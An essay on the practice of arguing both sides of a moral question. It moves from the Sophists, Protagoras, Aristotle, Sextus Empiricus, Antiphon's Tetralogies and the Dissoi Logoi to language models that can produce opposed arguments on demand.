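# Arguing both sides of a moral question, from the Greek Sophists and skeptics to language models

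## What it means to argue both sides, and what might follow from it

To argue both sides of a question is to make a serious case for a claim and another for its opposite. One speaker may make both cases, or two speakers may make one each. Scholars call the pair of opposed arguments an antilogy, from a Greek word for contradiction. Greek teachers made arguing both sides a professional exercise in the fifth century BCE, and later Greek and Roman philosophers made it part of their methods, though they disagreed about what the ability to do it shows. Researchers have recently had language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, argue both sides and have measured how people respond. The philosophical difficulty arises whenever both cases are strong, and it is especially hard to resolve in ethics, where no measurement or later event is likely to settle which speaker was right.

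Ancient writers on ethics debated a case that illustrates the difficulty. A merchant brings a cargo of grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when grain there sells for a very high price. He knows that other grain ships will soon arrive, but the Rhodians do not. May he keep quiet and sell at the famine price?

A speaker for the merchant can start by pointing out that the man sells good grain, tells no lies about it, and forces nobody to buy it. Sellers routinely know things about the market that their customers do not, and few people think a shopkeeper must announce that the shop next door will be cheaper on Monday. The merchant also took the risk of the voyage and got there first. If he has to give away the benefit of that, the next merchant will have less reason to hurry to a starving city.

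A speaker for the Rhodians can start by arguing that the merchant keeps quiet because nobody would pay his price if they knew what he knows, so part of his profit comes from their ignorance and not from the service he does them. The Rhodians are hungry, and some will go into debt for bread they could afford a few days later. The shopkeeper is a poor comparison, since overpaying for a lamp doesn't ruin a family. And the merchant would surely complain if someone who sold him a ship treated him this way.

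Suppose a listener finds each speech convincing while hearing it and cannot say afterward that either was better. The listener might conclude at least three things.

### Suspension, relativism, or distrust of persuasiveness

The listener could suspend judgment, neither affirming nor denying that the merchant may keep quiet. If the reasons on the two sides are equally strong, believing either speaker would be arbitrary, perhaps a matter of who spoke last. Sextus Empiricus, the main surviving source for one school of ancient skeptics, built a philosophical practice on this response. But it assumes that if the listener finds the speeches equally convincing, the reasons are equally good. A listener who is tired or badly informed, or who has heard only two of twenty possible speeches, may find the speeches equally convincing even when one side has better reasons.

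A more generous reaction is that both speakers are right. Silence is permissible for merchants, to whom it seems permissible, and wrong for Rhodians, to whom it seems wrong. This is relativism, and ancient writers ascribed a version of it to the Sophist Protagoras. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism* (2010), when a thing seems one way to one person and a contrary way to another, the relativist concludes that for each person it is as it seems, while a skeptic like Sextus keeps investigating which way it is. Relativism explains why both speeches sounded right, but it does so by removing the disagreement. If the wind is cold for me and warm for you, we have not contradicted each other, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists* (2011) points out about Protagoras. The Rhodians presumably do mean to contradict the merchant. They also have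 to buy from him, and relativism gives the two sides no way to decide whose standard governs the sale.

Alternatively, the listener may have learned something about speeches and very little about merchants. How far an argument persuades its hearers depends on its wording, order and examples and on the speaker's confidence, as well as on the merits of the case. If a skilled speaker could have given an equally persuasive speech whichever answer was correct, then hearing one speech is no evidence for its conclusion, and hearing one on each side is no evidence that the question is evenly balanced. The speeches therefore give the listener no reason to change their view. Someone who already had good grounds for thinking such concealment wrong can go on thinking so, rather than suspending judgment.

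Whether this distrust is justified depends on how closely persuasiveness tracks truth, and Aristotle thought it did so fairly closely. In the *Rhetoric* (available in English from the Perseus Digital Library), he wrote that the truer and better side of a question is, as a rule, "naturally always easier to prove" and more persuasive. He concluded that when a court or assembly decides badly, the advocates on the losing side must be at fault, because the true and the just are naturally stronger than their opposites. On this view, if two speeches about the merchant are equally persuasive, the speaker with the worse case was probably the better speaker. Whether truth has this advantage is partly an empirical question. Where the correct answer is independently known, researchers can have speakers argue for and against it and count how many listeners each side persuades.

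### Persuasive, valid and sound

An argument can be called "convincing" for several merits that logicians distinguish. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness*, a deductive argument is valid when its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false. It is sound when it is valid and its premises are also true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, all toasters are made of gold, everything made of gold can travel through time, and therefore toasters can travel through time. This argument is valid but persuades nobody, because its premises are false. In another, all popes live at the Vatican, John Paul II lives there, and therefore he is a pope. A reader in his lifetime might well have found this convincing, since the premises and conclusion were all true. But the argument is invalid, because the same reasoning would also lead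 to the conclusion that anyone else living there was a pope.

The two speeches about the merchant can be squeezed into valid form:

- Whoever sells without lying or using force does the buyer no wrong. The merchant sells without lying or using force. Therefore the merchant does the buyer no wrong.
- Whoever profits by hiding from buyers something they badly need to know wrongs them. The merchant profits in this way. Therefore the merchant wrongs the buyer.

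In a perfectly balanced pair of deductive arguments, each conclusion follows from its premises, but the conclusions contradict each other, so at most one is true. Since a sound argument always has a true conclusion, at least one of the arguments is unsound and must contain a false premise. A listener who found both persuasive therefore knows that at least one of them is unsound, but not which. This shows that persuasiveness does not guarantee soundness. A relativist can avoid this result only by denying that the conclusions really contradict each other.

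Both arguments may still be unsound, because a conclusion can be true even when the argument for it is bad, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. Perhaps the merchant's silence is wrong for a reason that neither speaker thought of.

Logic can handle only part of the problem, because real moral speeches are rarely deductions. The speaker for the merchant doesn't need a premise as strong as "whoever sells without lying or using force does the buyer no wrong," which many people would immediately reject. He instead offers considerations such as the risk, the speed, and the ordinary practice of trade, and the speaker for the Rhodians offers others. All of these may be true, and each may support its side. In that case the listener has no false premise to find and has to decide how much weight each consideration deserves. The case for suspending judgment looks strongest here, because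 the two speeches might be as evenly matched in merit as they are in persuasiveness.

### Suspending judgment and denying that there is an answer

"I can't decide," "nobody can know" and "there's no right answer" are different positions, though people often move from the first to one of the others. The difference matters throughout the ancient debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) describes three results that Sextus thought an inquiry could have. The inquirer finds that the reasons on one side outweigh the others, denies that anyone can find the answer, or finds that the reasons balance so far and keeps looking. Only the person who keeps looking has suspended judgment in Sextus's sense.

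Suspending judgment also requires more than lacking a belief. The entry quotes Jonathan Barnes, a modern scholar of ancient philosophy, who defines a person as skeptical about a proposition if they have considered whether it is true and believe neither it nor its opposite. Someone who has never heard of the merchant has no belief about him, but has not suspended judgment about him. A listener who hears only the speech in his favor, finds a flaw in it and remains undecided has not suspended judgment either, because they must also hear the Rhodians' case.

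Denial is a much larger commitment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Skepticism* (2002) distinguishes several forms of it, including the claim that nobody ever knows a substantive moral belief to be true and the claim that no such belief is true. Each is a universal claim about morality that conflicts with what most people suppose, so anyone who asserts it seems to owe an argument. Pyrrhonian skeptics about moral knowledge, named for the ancient school, withhold assent even on whether such knowledge is possible, so they may have a lighter burden of proof.

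The two good speeches seem unlikely to supply the argument that denial needs. The encyclopedia discusses much broader evidence of the same kind, that intelligent, well-meaning people disagree about abortion, capital punishment, euthanasia and much else. Some of them might agree if they were better informed or less partial, and a disagreement that can be resolved does not support moral skepticism. The skeptic would have to show that moral disagreements cannot be resolved on any issue, and the existence of disagreement alone does not show that. One pair of speeches about a cargo of grain is even weaker evidence.

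Suspending judgment also faces a standard objection. The merchant in the harbor will either speak up or stay silent, whatever he does or doesn't believe. Ancient opponents of the skeptics argued that a person without beliefs could not act at all. The skeptics replied that people can act on something weaker than belief, such as what looks plausible or how things appear.

### Sophists, Academics and Pyrrhonians

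The Sophists were traveling teachers who educated the sons of wealthy Greeks for a fee in the second half of the fifth century BCE, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Sophists (Ancient Greek)*. Democratic Athens rewarded people who could speak well in court and in the assembly, and the Sophists taught that skill. They had no organization or common doctrine, but they took pride in arguing persuasively on both sides of an issue, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts their debates among the ancestors of skeptical argument. The Academic skeptics led the school Plato had founded in Athens, which turned skeptical under Arcesilaus in the 260s BCE and whose most famous later head was Carneades. Their usual opponents were the Stoics, who held that some impressions have a feature that shows they are true. The Pyrrhonian skeptics took their name from Pyrrho of Elis,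 who wrote nothing and may not have been a skeptic in their sense. Their movement seems to begin with Aenesidemus, who left the Academy because he thought it had become dogmatic. The fullest account of it comes from Sextus, a physician and philosopher.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| c. 490–420 BCE | Life of Protagoras, one of the earliest Sophists |
| End of the fifth century BCE | Usual dating of the *Dissoi Logoi*, an anonymous collection of opposed arguments |
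| c. 365–270 BCE | Life of Pyrrho |
| 260s BCE | Arcesilaus becomes head of the Academy |
| 156/5 BCE | Carneades visits Rome on an embassy from Athens |
| First century BCE | Aenesidemus breaks with the Academy |
| c. 200 CE | Sextus Empiricus writes at about this time; scholars' estimates run from 100 to 250 |

These people argued both sides for different purposes. Sextus did it to reach suspension of judgment and, after that, tranquillity. Cicero wrote in *De officiis* (*On Duties*) that his own school, the Academy, compares the arguments on each side to see which view is more probable, which assumes that one side often is. Aristotle was no skeptic, but he too wanted speakers to be able to prove opposites, so that they would see the real state of the case and could answer an opponent who argued unfairly. He added that nobody ought to persuade people to do wrong. Sextus accused the Academics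 of asserting that nobody can discover the truth, which would put them among the deniers. Scholars still disagree about whether that was fair, since the Academics may only have been using Stoic premises against the Stoics.

### Speakers for hire

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly choosing a plausible next fragment. Its developers start with an enormous body of writing and adjust the program's internal numbers, often many billions of them, until it becomes good at guessing how each passage continues. They then train it further to follow requests. The original writing includes defenses of almost every position that anyone has thought worth defending, in sermons, legal briefs, pamphlets and quarrels on internet forums. As a result, users can specify which side to argue just as they specify the length or the language. A user who asks for the best case for the merchant's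 silence gets one in seconds, for pennies at most, and can get the case against it by changing a few words. Developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so a given model will not defend every position.

The instruction can be very plain. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) used a prompt that told a model to change another agent's opinion about how to respond to a moral problem. A further paragraph specified the means, such as using only facts and research, or appealing to values the other party already held. Models can also argue from a whole moral theory when asked. *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026) lists among their strengths the ability to argue consistently from deontological principles, which judge acts by rules and duties, or from utilitarian ones, which judge acts by their total effect on well-being. *Consistency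 Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a training method in which a single model writes competing arguments about the same dilemma, each from an assigned ethical framework. ("Validity" here concerns whether consistent answers are a sign of good moral judgment, not logical form.) The skill is not limited to one company's models. *Building Resilient Information Ecosystems* (2025) compared GPT-4, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, all now old models, and found that they used the same persuasive techniques, though the moral framing of their messages could differ.

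In the ancient world, producing two equally fine speeches on opposite sides took a trained speaker and a good deal of preparation, so a person who heard such a pair might reasonably have supposed that the question was unusual. Someone with a language model can now request a pair on any question, including questions whose answers they already know. If those pairs are also evenly matched, then an evenly matched pair is no sign of an open question. If the true side is still more persuasive, as Aristotle expected, it may still be worth hearing both.

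## Protagoras and making the weaker argument the stronger

Protagoras of Abdera, one of the earliest Sophists, held that there are two opposed arguments on every matter and claimed that he could make the weaker argument the stronger. Later writers kept repeating both claims, and his critics heard the second as an offer to help pupils win cases they deserved to lose. None of his books survives to show what he meant. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), the standard edition has fewer than ten authentic fragments, and most, perhaps all, of the ancient reports come from writers with some polemical purpose.

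### The ancient witnesses

The claim about opposed arguments comes from Diogenes Laertius's *Vitae philosophorum* (1925 translation), a collection of philosophers' lives from about the third century CE, some six hundred years after Protagoras died. Diogenes says Protagoras was the first to hold that every question has "two sides" that oppose each other, and the first to put this into practice. A more literal translation, in the online collection *Protagoras: Fragments*, has "two arguments" instead of "two sides." On the literal version, the claim is about the arguments speakers can make, and a speaker may be able to argue each side of a question that is not really open.

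Diogenes also lists two books of opposing arguments among Protagoras's works. No pair that Protagoras wrote survives, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds no sign of paired arguments in what remains of his two most famous books. Diogenes complains that Protagoras neglected meaning in favor of verbal quibbling.

Seneca's letter *On Liberal and Vocational Studies*, from the first century CE, is earlier than Diogenes and more hostile. Seneca, a Stoic, lists Protagoras among philosophers who wasted their ingenuity. He says Protagoras held that "one can take either side on any question and debate it with equal success," including the question of whether every subject can be debated from either side. "Equal success" is a stronger claim than anything in Diogenes, who mentions only that the two arguments exist. Seneca then concludes that, if he follows Protagoras, everything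 in nature is doubtful. That doesn't follow, because a good speaker might defend a right or a wrong answer to a sum with equal success before people who can't add, without making the sum any more doubtful.

Protagoras claimed that every question can be argued on both sides, including the question of whether this is so. Seneca seems to think that applying the claim to itself makes it look silly, but it holds up quite well. Someone who argues ably that certain questions have only one defensible side does not refute Protagoras, because he said that an opposing argument would be available.

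One older source for the boast about the weaker argument is Aristophanes' comedy *Clouds*, staged in 423 BCE, when Protagoras was probably still alive. In it, an old man with heavy debts wants his son to learn the argument that wins even when it is in the wrong, so that the family can cheat its creditors. Aristophanes brings the stronger and weaker arguments onstage as characters, and the weaker one wins. The teacher in the play is Socrates, but he gives the old man a lesson on the genders of nouns, a subject Protagoras was known for. A comedy is poor evidence of what anyone taught, but this one does show that an Athenian audience could recognize the phrase and associate it with dishonesty.

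In Plato's *Apology*, a version of the speech Socrates gave at his trial in 399 BCE, Socrates says that his oldest accusers charged him with making the weaker argument the stronger. He blames the comedy for spreading the charge and says that people make it against anyone who practices philosophy. The phrase seems to have been a stock insult by then, so its appearance in a hostile source can't prove that Protagoras used it. Aristotle, writing in the fourth century BCE, does connect the phrase to Protagoras by name. He thought that people were right to object to Protagoras's training, but he is the most useful of these witnesses because he gives an example.

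### The weak man and the strong man

Aristotle's example in the *Rhetoric* is an argument from likelihood (*eikos* is Greek for "likely"), meaning an argument about what probably happened, based on how people usually behave. A weak man on trial for assault argues that a man like him was unlikely to attack anyone. A strong man on trial for the same charge argues that he was unlikely to do it too, because he knew people would think him the likely attacker. If both defenses work, this kind of argument could clear anyone of assault, weak or strong.

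Aristotle thinks the weak man's likelihood is genuine and the strong man's holds only in a special sense. He compares the trick to a quibbler's inference that the improbable is probable because, as the tragic poet Agathon remarked, improbable things often happen. In both cases the speaker has dropped a qualification. A strong man who thinks carefully about how a jury will see him may be unlikely to hit anyone, but the defendant hasn't shown that he is that sort of man.

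*Reversing Perceptions Of Probability Through Self-Referential Argument* (2002), a conference paper on Protagoras, takes the strong man's side. It argues that people do think about what others expect of them, so the fact that everyone would suspect a man can be a real reason for him to hold back. But a man who foresees that a jury will accept this defense has a reason to go ahead with the assault, and a jury that foresees this has a reason to convict him. The paper concedes that such arguments predict nothing, because each step can be reversed by another.

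A simpler objection is that the defendant's argument counts caution twice. Suppose a town has as many strong men as weak ones, and strong men commit eight of every ten assaults. Some strong men have surely held back for fear of suspicion, and without that fear the figure might be nine. Eight in ten already reflects their caution, so a juror has no reason to lower it just because strong men are cautious. To justify a lower figure, the defendant needs evidence that he is more cautious than strong men generally are.

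This assumes that the jury starts from frequencies, which a Greek jury may not have done. The 2002 paper points out that *eikos* comes from a verb meaning "to resemble." On this reading, a likely culprit is someone who resembles the popular picture of a culprit. The popular picture of a violent strong man probably leaves out his second thoughts, in which case the defense is a fair reminder of them. The defense also becomes useful to people with undeserved bad reputations.

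Plato disliked arguments from likelihood for a different reason. In his *Phaedrus*, Socrates imagines a weak but brave man who beats up a strong coward and takes his cloak. Tisias, an early Sicilian rhetorician, would have both men lie in court because the true story is unlikely. The coward should say that his attacker had help. The brave man should say that they were alone, and then ask how a small man like him could have attacked a big one. Aristotle associated the strong man's defense with Corax, another Sicilian, and *The paradox of the inverse probability argument* reads Corax as trying to discredit arguments from likelihood by showing how easily a speaker can reverse them.

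A story about Protagoras's fees has a similar structure. His pupil Euathlus had agreed to pay once he won a case, but he hadn't won any. As Diogenes tells it, Protagoras said he would sue, and that if he won he would be owed the money for winning, and if Euathlus won he would be owed it because Euathlus had won a case. In an older version, about Corax and Tisias, the pupil replies that if he wins, he needn't pay because he has won, and if he loses, he needn't pay because he still hasn't won a case. Both stories are probably fiction. The two arguments balance perfectly and both are bad, because teacher and pupil each appeal to the verdict when it suits them and to the contract when it doesn't.

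### One murder in four speeches

The best surviving examples of this kind of reversal are in Antiphon's *Tetralogies*, three sets of four speeches for imaginary homicide trials. Hoffman, in *Murder in sophistopolis*, calls them arguably the oldest surviving Greek courtroom speeches and notes that tradition ascribes them to Antiphon, an Athenian speechwriter. In each set, the prosecution and the defense both speak twice, as they did in real Athenian homicide trials. The law in the speeches may be less realistic. Scholars have argued about its accuracy since the nineteenth century, as Gagarin (1978) recounts in *The Prohibition of Just and Unjust Homicide in Antiphon's Tetralogies*.

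In the First Tetralogy, somebody kills a man and his slave at night in a deserted place but does not take their clothes. Before dying, the slave names the defendant, an old enemy of his master.

The prosecutor first rules out other explanations. Robbers would not have left the clothes after taking such a risk. If a drunk had killed him, the drunk's companions would know who did it. People don't quarrel in deserted places in the middle of the night, and a killer who mistook his victim for someone else would not have killed the slave as well. The prosecutor concludes that the murder was deliberate, and that the most likely murderer is the man who had suffered most from the victim and expected to suffer more. The defendant had lost a series of lawsuits, and the dead man had recently charged him with embezzling two talents of sacred money, a very large sum.

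In reply, the defendant uses his own motive as evidence of his innocence. If the feud makes the jury suspect him now, he argues, he could have foreseen that it would, so he was more likely to stop anyone else from plotting the murder than to commit it himself. Plenty of other people hated the victim almost as much, and they knew that he would get the blame. Perhaps robbers left the clothes because passersby frightened them off, or perhaps the victim had seen some other crime and its perpetrators silenced him. The terrified slave probably recognized nobody and repeated what his masters suggested. The lawsuit threatened only the defendant's property, while a murder trial would threaten his life.

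In his second speech, the prosecutor answers these points in turn. He says passersby would have found the slave conscious, questioned him, and reported what he said. News of another crime that night would have come out. If knowing he would be suspected could deter a man as desperate as the defendant, it would have deterred everybody with less at stake, and nobody would have planned the murder. The defendant had also said that the jury's duty was to convict murderers, not likely murderers. The prosecutor agrees that this would be right if anyone knew who the murderer was, but since nobody does, he argues, the proof has to come from what was likely.

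The defendant, speaking last, replies that anyone who came upon men dying in the dark would run away. He adds that nobody can now cross-examine the slave or punish him for lying. The prosecutor had said that a rich man would kill to protect his wealth, and the defendant says that rich men want a quiet life, because any change is likely to be for the worse. He then changes his method and offers all his slaves for torture, the usual way for an Athenian court to obtain evidence from slaves, to prove that he was at home in bed that night.

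The case is fictional, so there is no culprit to discover, but it shows how the reversals work. Robbers take what they came for, and robbers who hear footsteps run. Both statements are true, and the defendant moves from the first to the second by supposing footsteps that no one reported hearing. Many of the other reversals also add a circumstance, and a speaker can nearly always think of one. A juror who judged only by how persuasive each speech felt might never ask whether there was any evidence for that circumstance.

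The speeches are also less evenly matched than they first appear. The prosecutor's answer about deterrence is good for much the same reason that the strong man's defense fails. The alibi differs in kind from the earlier arguments because questioning the slaves might show that it was false. It also comes in the last speech, when the prosecutor can no longer reply. If the defendant had offered it in his first speech, the prosecutor would have had to accept the test or explain why not.

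The Second Tetralogy concerns a boy who accidentally kills another boy with a javelin in a gymnasium. The prosecutor says that the facts are not in dispute, so the speakers have to argue about responsibility. Protagoras reportedly spent a whole day with the statesman Pericles discussing whether the correct account of a similar case would blame the javelin, the thrower, or the umpires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that different people would give different answers. A doctor who wants to know why the athlete died will name the javelin, the umpire will blame the thrower, and the organizer of the games will blame the umpire.

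### Weaker and stronger, or worse and better

In the Greek phrase about the two arguments, the comparatives *hēttō* and *kreittō* can refer to power or to quality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* gives both translations, "worse (or weaker)" and "better (or stronger)." In many English versions of Aristotle, Protagoras makes the worse argument *seem* the better. Edward Schiappa, a historian of rhetoric whose view the 2002 paper discusses, objects that the Greek has no word for "seem" and that "weaker" and "stronger" are more accurate.

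A translator who writes "making the weaker argument seem the stronger" has already accepted the critics' interpretation, in which the weaker argument has less merit and a speaker can only make it look better. If the weaker argument is only the one that is losing at the moment, however, a speaker can actually make it stronger by finding reasons that nobody has mentioned yet.

On that second interpretation, Protagoras was advertising training in advocacy. An innocent man under general suspicion has the weaker argument and needs help strengthening it. The training would help a guilty man just as much, which is what *Clouds* makes fun of. But the charge of corruption holds only if Protagoras meant his pupils to use the training for bad causes, and only his opponents suggest that he did.

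Schiappa thinks Protagoras had a larger purpose, which was to help the weak and downtrodden displace the old order. He bases this partly on *Clouds*, where the stronger argument speaks for noble birth and traditional honor, but a comedy is weak evidence for such a claim. The 2002 paper relies more on the context in Aristotle and supposes that the phrase named one technique, the strong man's kind of reversal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects the phrase with correctness. On this reading, Protagoras taught pupils to find which of two opposed arguments better suited the circumstances and then to make it persuasive. The better argument would then be the more useful one, not necessarily the truer one.

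Training in advocacy seems to me the safest interpretation, because it fits Diogenes's account of the debating contests and doesn't require Protagoras to have had a theory of truth. He apparently did have one, though. His book *Truth* began with the statement that man is the measure of all things, which Plato understood to mean that things are for each person as they appear to that person.

### The defense that Plato wrote for him

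In Plato's *Theaetetus*, Socrates asks why anyone would pay a teacher if everyone is already right, and he makes up the answer that Protagoras, who is dead by then, might have given. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the speech still probably conveys some of Protagoras's views.

The speech starts with a sick man, to whom food tastes bitter and is bitter. A doctor gives him drugs that change his condition, rather than correcting a false belief about the food, and afterward the food tastes pleasant, and is pleasant, to him. In the same way, a Sophist uses words to replace appearances with ones that are better but no truer. A wise public speaker, for example, makes beneficial practices seem just to a city where harmful ones seemed just before.

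This would explain how someone who thought that no opinion was false could still teach, and why he would want pupils to be able to argue for either side. They could then strengthen whichever argument leads people to the better condition. But if the patient insists that he was better off before, then on the measure doctrine that is true for him, and the doctor has no special authority. If the doctor is right whatever the patient thinks, some truths about what is good for people do not depend on how things appear to them. The doctrine would then fail in ethics and politics, where Protagoras needs it.

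Plato also makes an argument about prediction, which Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, calls the "Future Argument" and distinguishes from the more famous charge of self-refutation. A patient believes that he won't have a fever tomorrow, and his doctor believes that he will. Tomorrow the patient's own experience may contradict what he believes today. A doctor who promises to make food taste better is also making a prediction, and so is a speaker who tells a city that a law will benefit it. The wise man in the defense therefore has to make *truer* predictions than other people.

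The comparison with medicine has another weakness. Drugs change how food tastes to the patient but leave him able to judge whether he is glad to have taken them, whereas moral persuasion may change the judgment he would use to evaluate it. Suppose a speaker convinces the Rhodians in the earlier example that the grain merchant owes them no warning about the ships behind him. They may then pay the famine price contentedly. Their contentment can't be evidence that the speaker improved their view, because he caused it.

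### Does the doctrine refute itself?

Later in the *Theaetetus*, Socrates argues that the measure doctrine is self-defeating. Chappell (2006) quotes a short version that Sextus Empiricus credits to Democritus and Plato. If every appearance is true, then the appearance that *not* every appearance is true is also true, so the original claim is false. Most people think that some opinions are false, so Protagoras has to admit that they are right.

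The argument is good as stated, but it leaves out a qualification. On the usual interpretation, Protagoras held that what appears to me is true *for me*, so the argument shows only that his doctrine is false for most people. It can still be true for Protagoras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a long scholarly debate, with no agreement, on whether Plato's argument survives this reply. Plato may have had doubts himself, since his Socrates goes on to admit that Protagoras would not accept the refutation if he were present, as McCoy observes in *Reason and dialectic in the argument against Protagoras in the Theaetetus*.

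The reply creates a dilemma, however. If the doctrine is true only for those who believe it, Protagoras is only telling his opponents about himself, which gives them no reason to agree. If it is true for everyone, including those who reject it, then at least one truth does not depend on how things appear to anyone.

The doctrine also means that seemingly opposed arguments do not conflict, as with the two speeches about the merchant. Diogenes attributes to Protagoras the claim that contradiction is impossible, and the doctrine does seem to imply this. But if so, there are not two opposed arguments on every matter, and perhaps not on any.

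So the two doctrines fit together badly, and the claim about opposed arguments is stronger on its own. A person can believe that skilled speakers will find something to say on each side of any question and still believe that one side is wrong. Aristotle held roughly this view.

### Aristotle on arguing opposites

Aristotle condemned the strong man's trick but wanted speakers to learn how such tricks work. He writes that only rhetoric and dialectic (reasoned debate by question and answer) prove opposites, and that "what makes the sophist is not the faculty but the moral purpose," in the translation at the Perseus Digital Library. He thinks it absurd to be ashamed of being unable to defend oneself with one's body but not of being unable to do so with speech, which is more distinctively human. He answers the objection that an unjust speaker can do great harm by saying that the same is true of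 every good thing except virtue, and especially of the most useful ones, such as strength, wealth and generalship.

In the *Topics*, his handbook of dialectic, Aristotle recommends arguing both sides for a reason unrelated to winning, which is that a person who can raise difficulties on both sides of a question will more easily see what is true and what is false in it. For example, someone who has read only the first speech of Antiphon's First Tetralogy may not notice that its argument for ruling out robbers as the killers assumes that nobody disturbed them.

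This fits Aristotle's belief in a truth advantage, the supposed tendency of true claims to be easier to argue for persuasively than false ones. He bases it on a fairly optimistic view of people, who he says have "a sufficient natural capacity for the truth" and in most cases attain it. But he thinks true claims still need skillful argument. He says that even the most exact knowledge will fail to persuade some audiences, and that speakers must then argue from opinions their hearers already accept. A jury may well fall for the strong man's defense if nobody points out the missing qualification, and an opponent who has practiced the same defense is the person most likely to do so.

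The weakness of Aristotle's position is that he can always blame the advocates when the worse side wins. Experiments on questions with known answers can test whether the better side has an advantage, but only if the speakers are equally skilled.

Aristotle meant the advantage to cover justice as well as truth, but the claim about justice needs more support. In a real murder trial the facts can help the honest speaker. A man who was at home in bed probably has a household that saw him there, while a man who was elsewhere has to rely on his slaves to lie. The speakers in the merchant's case accept the same facts about the grain, the ships and the famine, so neither has to maintain a false story. If the better side still has an advantage, it must come from the listeners' ability to recognize justice when they hear a case for it, which Aristotle assumes they have. Protagoras, at least as Plato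 presents him, thought that a speaker could change what seemed just to them.

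## The opposed arguments of the Dissoi Logoi

Protagoras's books of opposing arguments are lost, but a short work of the same kind survives, and most scholars think he influenced it. Its unknown author wrote in Doric, the Greek of Sparta and Sicily among other places, with some forms from other dialects. No title survives, so editors call it the *Dissoi Logoi* after its first two words, which T. M. Robinson's 1979 translation renders as "contrasting arguments."

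In *Dissoi Logoi*, a new edition with commentary, Molinelli (2018) counts 22 manuscripts from the fourteenth to the sixteenth century in which the work follows the writings of Sextus Empiricus. The copyists noted that they were unsure whether Sextus had written it too. In *On the Unity of the Dissoi Logoi*, Wolfsdorf (2020) supposes that an earlier editor put it there as an early example of skeptical argument. The text breaks off in a chapter on memory, where most manuscripts have a note that the rest is missing.

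### Date and purpose

The main clue to the date is a list of victories. The author says he will begin with the most recent events, and the first victory he names is Sparta's over Athens and its allies, which ended the Peloponnesian War in 404 BCE. He doesn't mention the Corinthian War, which began in the 390s, so Robinson and most scholars since have dated the work to about 400. Molinelli defends a date between 355 and 338. The author opposes choosing officials by lot partly because the lot may fall on enemies of democracy, and Molinelli finds a close parallel only in a speech that Isocrates, an Athenian teacher of rhetoric, wrote around 355. The author also never mentions Macedon's power, and Macedon defeated the Greeks at Chaeronea in 338. His mixed dialect resembles a common form of Doric that came into use late in the fourth century.

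The earlier date still seems more likely. Isocrates might have borrowed the argument about the lot, or he and the author might both have heard it from someone else. Molinelli allows that a later writer could have rewritten an older work in the newer dialect, though he doubts that anyone did. He also treats the author's silence about Macedon as evidence but discounts the author's silence about the Corinthian War. By 355 Thebes had crushed a Spartan army at Leuctra, so an author listing famous victories would hardly have called Sparta's victory half a century earlier the most recent.

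Robinson thought the text was a Sophist's lecture notes, fairly full but unpolished. The author often ends an argument with a phrase meaning that the same goes for the other cases, and Robinson thought a lecturer would have expanded on it aloud. Molinelli agrees that the author was a Sophist but thinks the author finished the work and meant people to read it. In his view, the phrase only generalizes from the examples, and the gaps in the text come from damage to the manuscripts. He also notes that the author closes one chapter by saying that his argument has had a beginning, a middle and an end.

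It is harder to tell what the author believed. In chapter 1 he says of those who think good and bad are the same, "I side with the latter group," but a little later he says that he himself distinguishes the two. Wolfsdorf finds this puzzling. Probably "I" means whoever is making the speech at that point, as it does when Antiphon writes for a prosecutor and then for a defendant. But the author does seem to take sides later. In chapter 5 he says that people who claim that the mad and the wise say and do the same things "are in error." In chapter 6 he calls the argument that wisdom and excellence can't be taught "exceedingly simple-minded," but adds that he isn't claiming they can be taught, only that the arguments against it don't satisfy him.

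The two-sided form stops there, about two-thirds of the way through. The remaining chapters attack the choice of officials by lot, praise a single skill that supposedly gives its owner knowledge of everything, and explain how to train the memory. Wolfsdorf thinks the opposed arguments advertised that skill, with the author puzzling his audience and then offering to teach them how to resolve the puzzles. If so, he thought that a listener torn between two speeches needed lessons, and he had no interest in suspending judgment. His case for the skill is poor. He reasons that anyone who has mastered every kind of speech must know everything, because speeches are about everything, but a person can speak well about surgery without knowing how to perform it.

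### Good and bad

In each of the first four chapters, one speaker argues that two opposites are the same, and another argues that they are different, because "as the name differs, so likewise does the reality."

In chapter 1, the speaker who argues that good and bad are the same says that illness is bad for the sick but good for doctors, and that death is bad for the dying but good for undertakers and gravediggers. A good harvest benefits farmers but hurts merchants. A collision at sea is bad for shipowners but brings work to shipbuilders. He gives similar examples about broken pots, worn-out shoes, footraces and wars, and ends with the battle of the gods and the Giants, which was good for the gods and bad for the Giants.

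The speaker who argues that good and bad are different draws absurd consequences from the claim that they are the same. If your parents have done you a great deal of good, you owe them a great deal of good in return, and so, if good and bad are the same, you owe them a great deal of harm. (Molinelli reads the Greek this way, adopting an earlier scholar's correction. In the manuscripts and in Robinson's translation, you have done good to your parents and so ought to harm them, which makes the talk of owing hard to follow.) By the same logic, anyone who has hurt an enemy has done him good, and the King of Persia may be no better off than a beggar.

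The two speakers need not disagree. Each example for sameness specifies whom something is good or bad for, so a doctor and his patient can both accept that the illness is bad for the patient and good for the doctor. The examples show that one thing can be good for some people and bad for others, but it doesn't follow that good and bad are the same. A farm can lie north of one village and south of another, but north and south are still different directions.

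The speaker for difference also ignores whom an act is good or bad for. What your parents did was good for you, and though it may have been bad for a brother who got less, that gives you no reason to harm them. Molinelli identifies the mistake as a fallacy that Aristotle later classified. It drops a qualification, as Aristotle found that the strong man's defense did.

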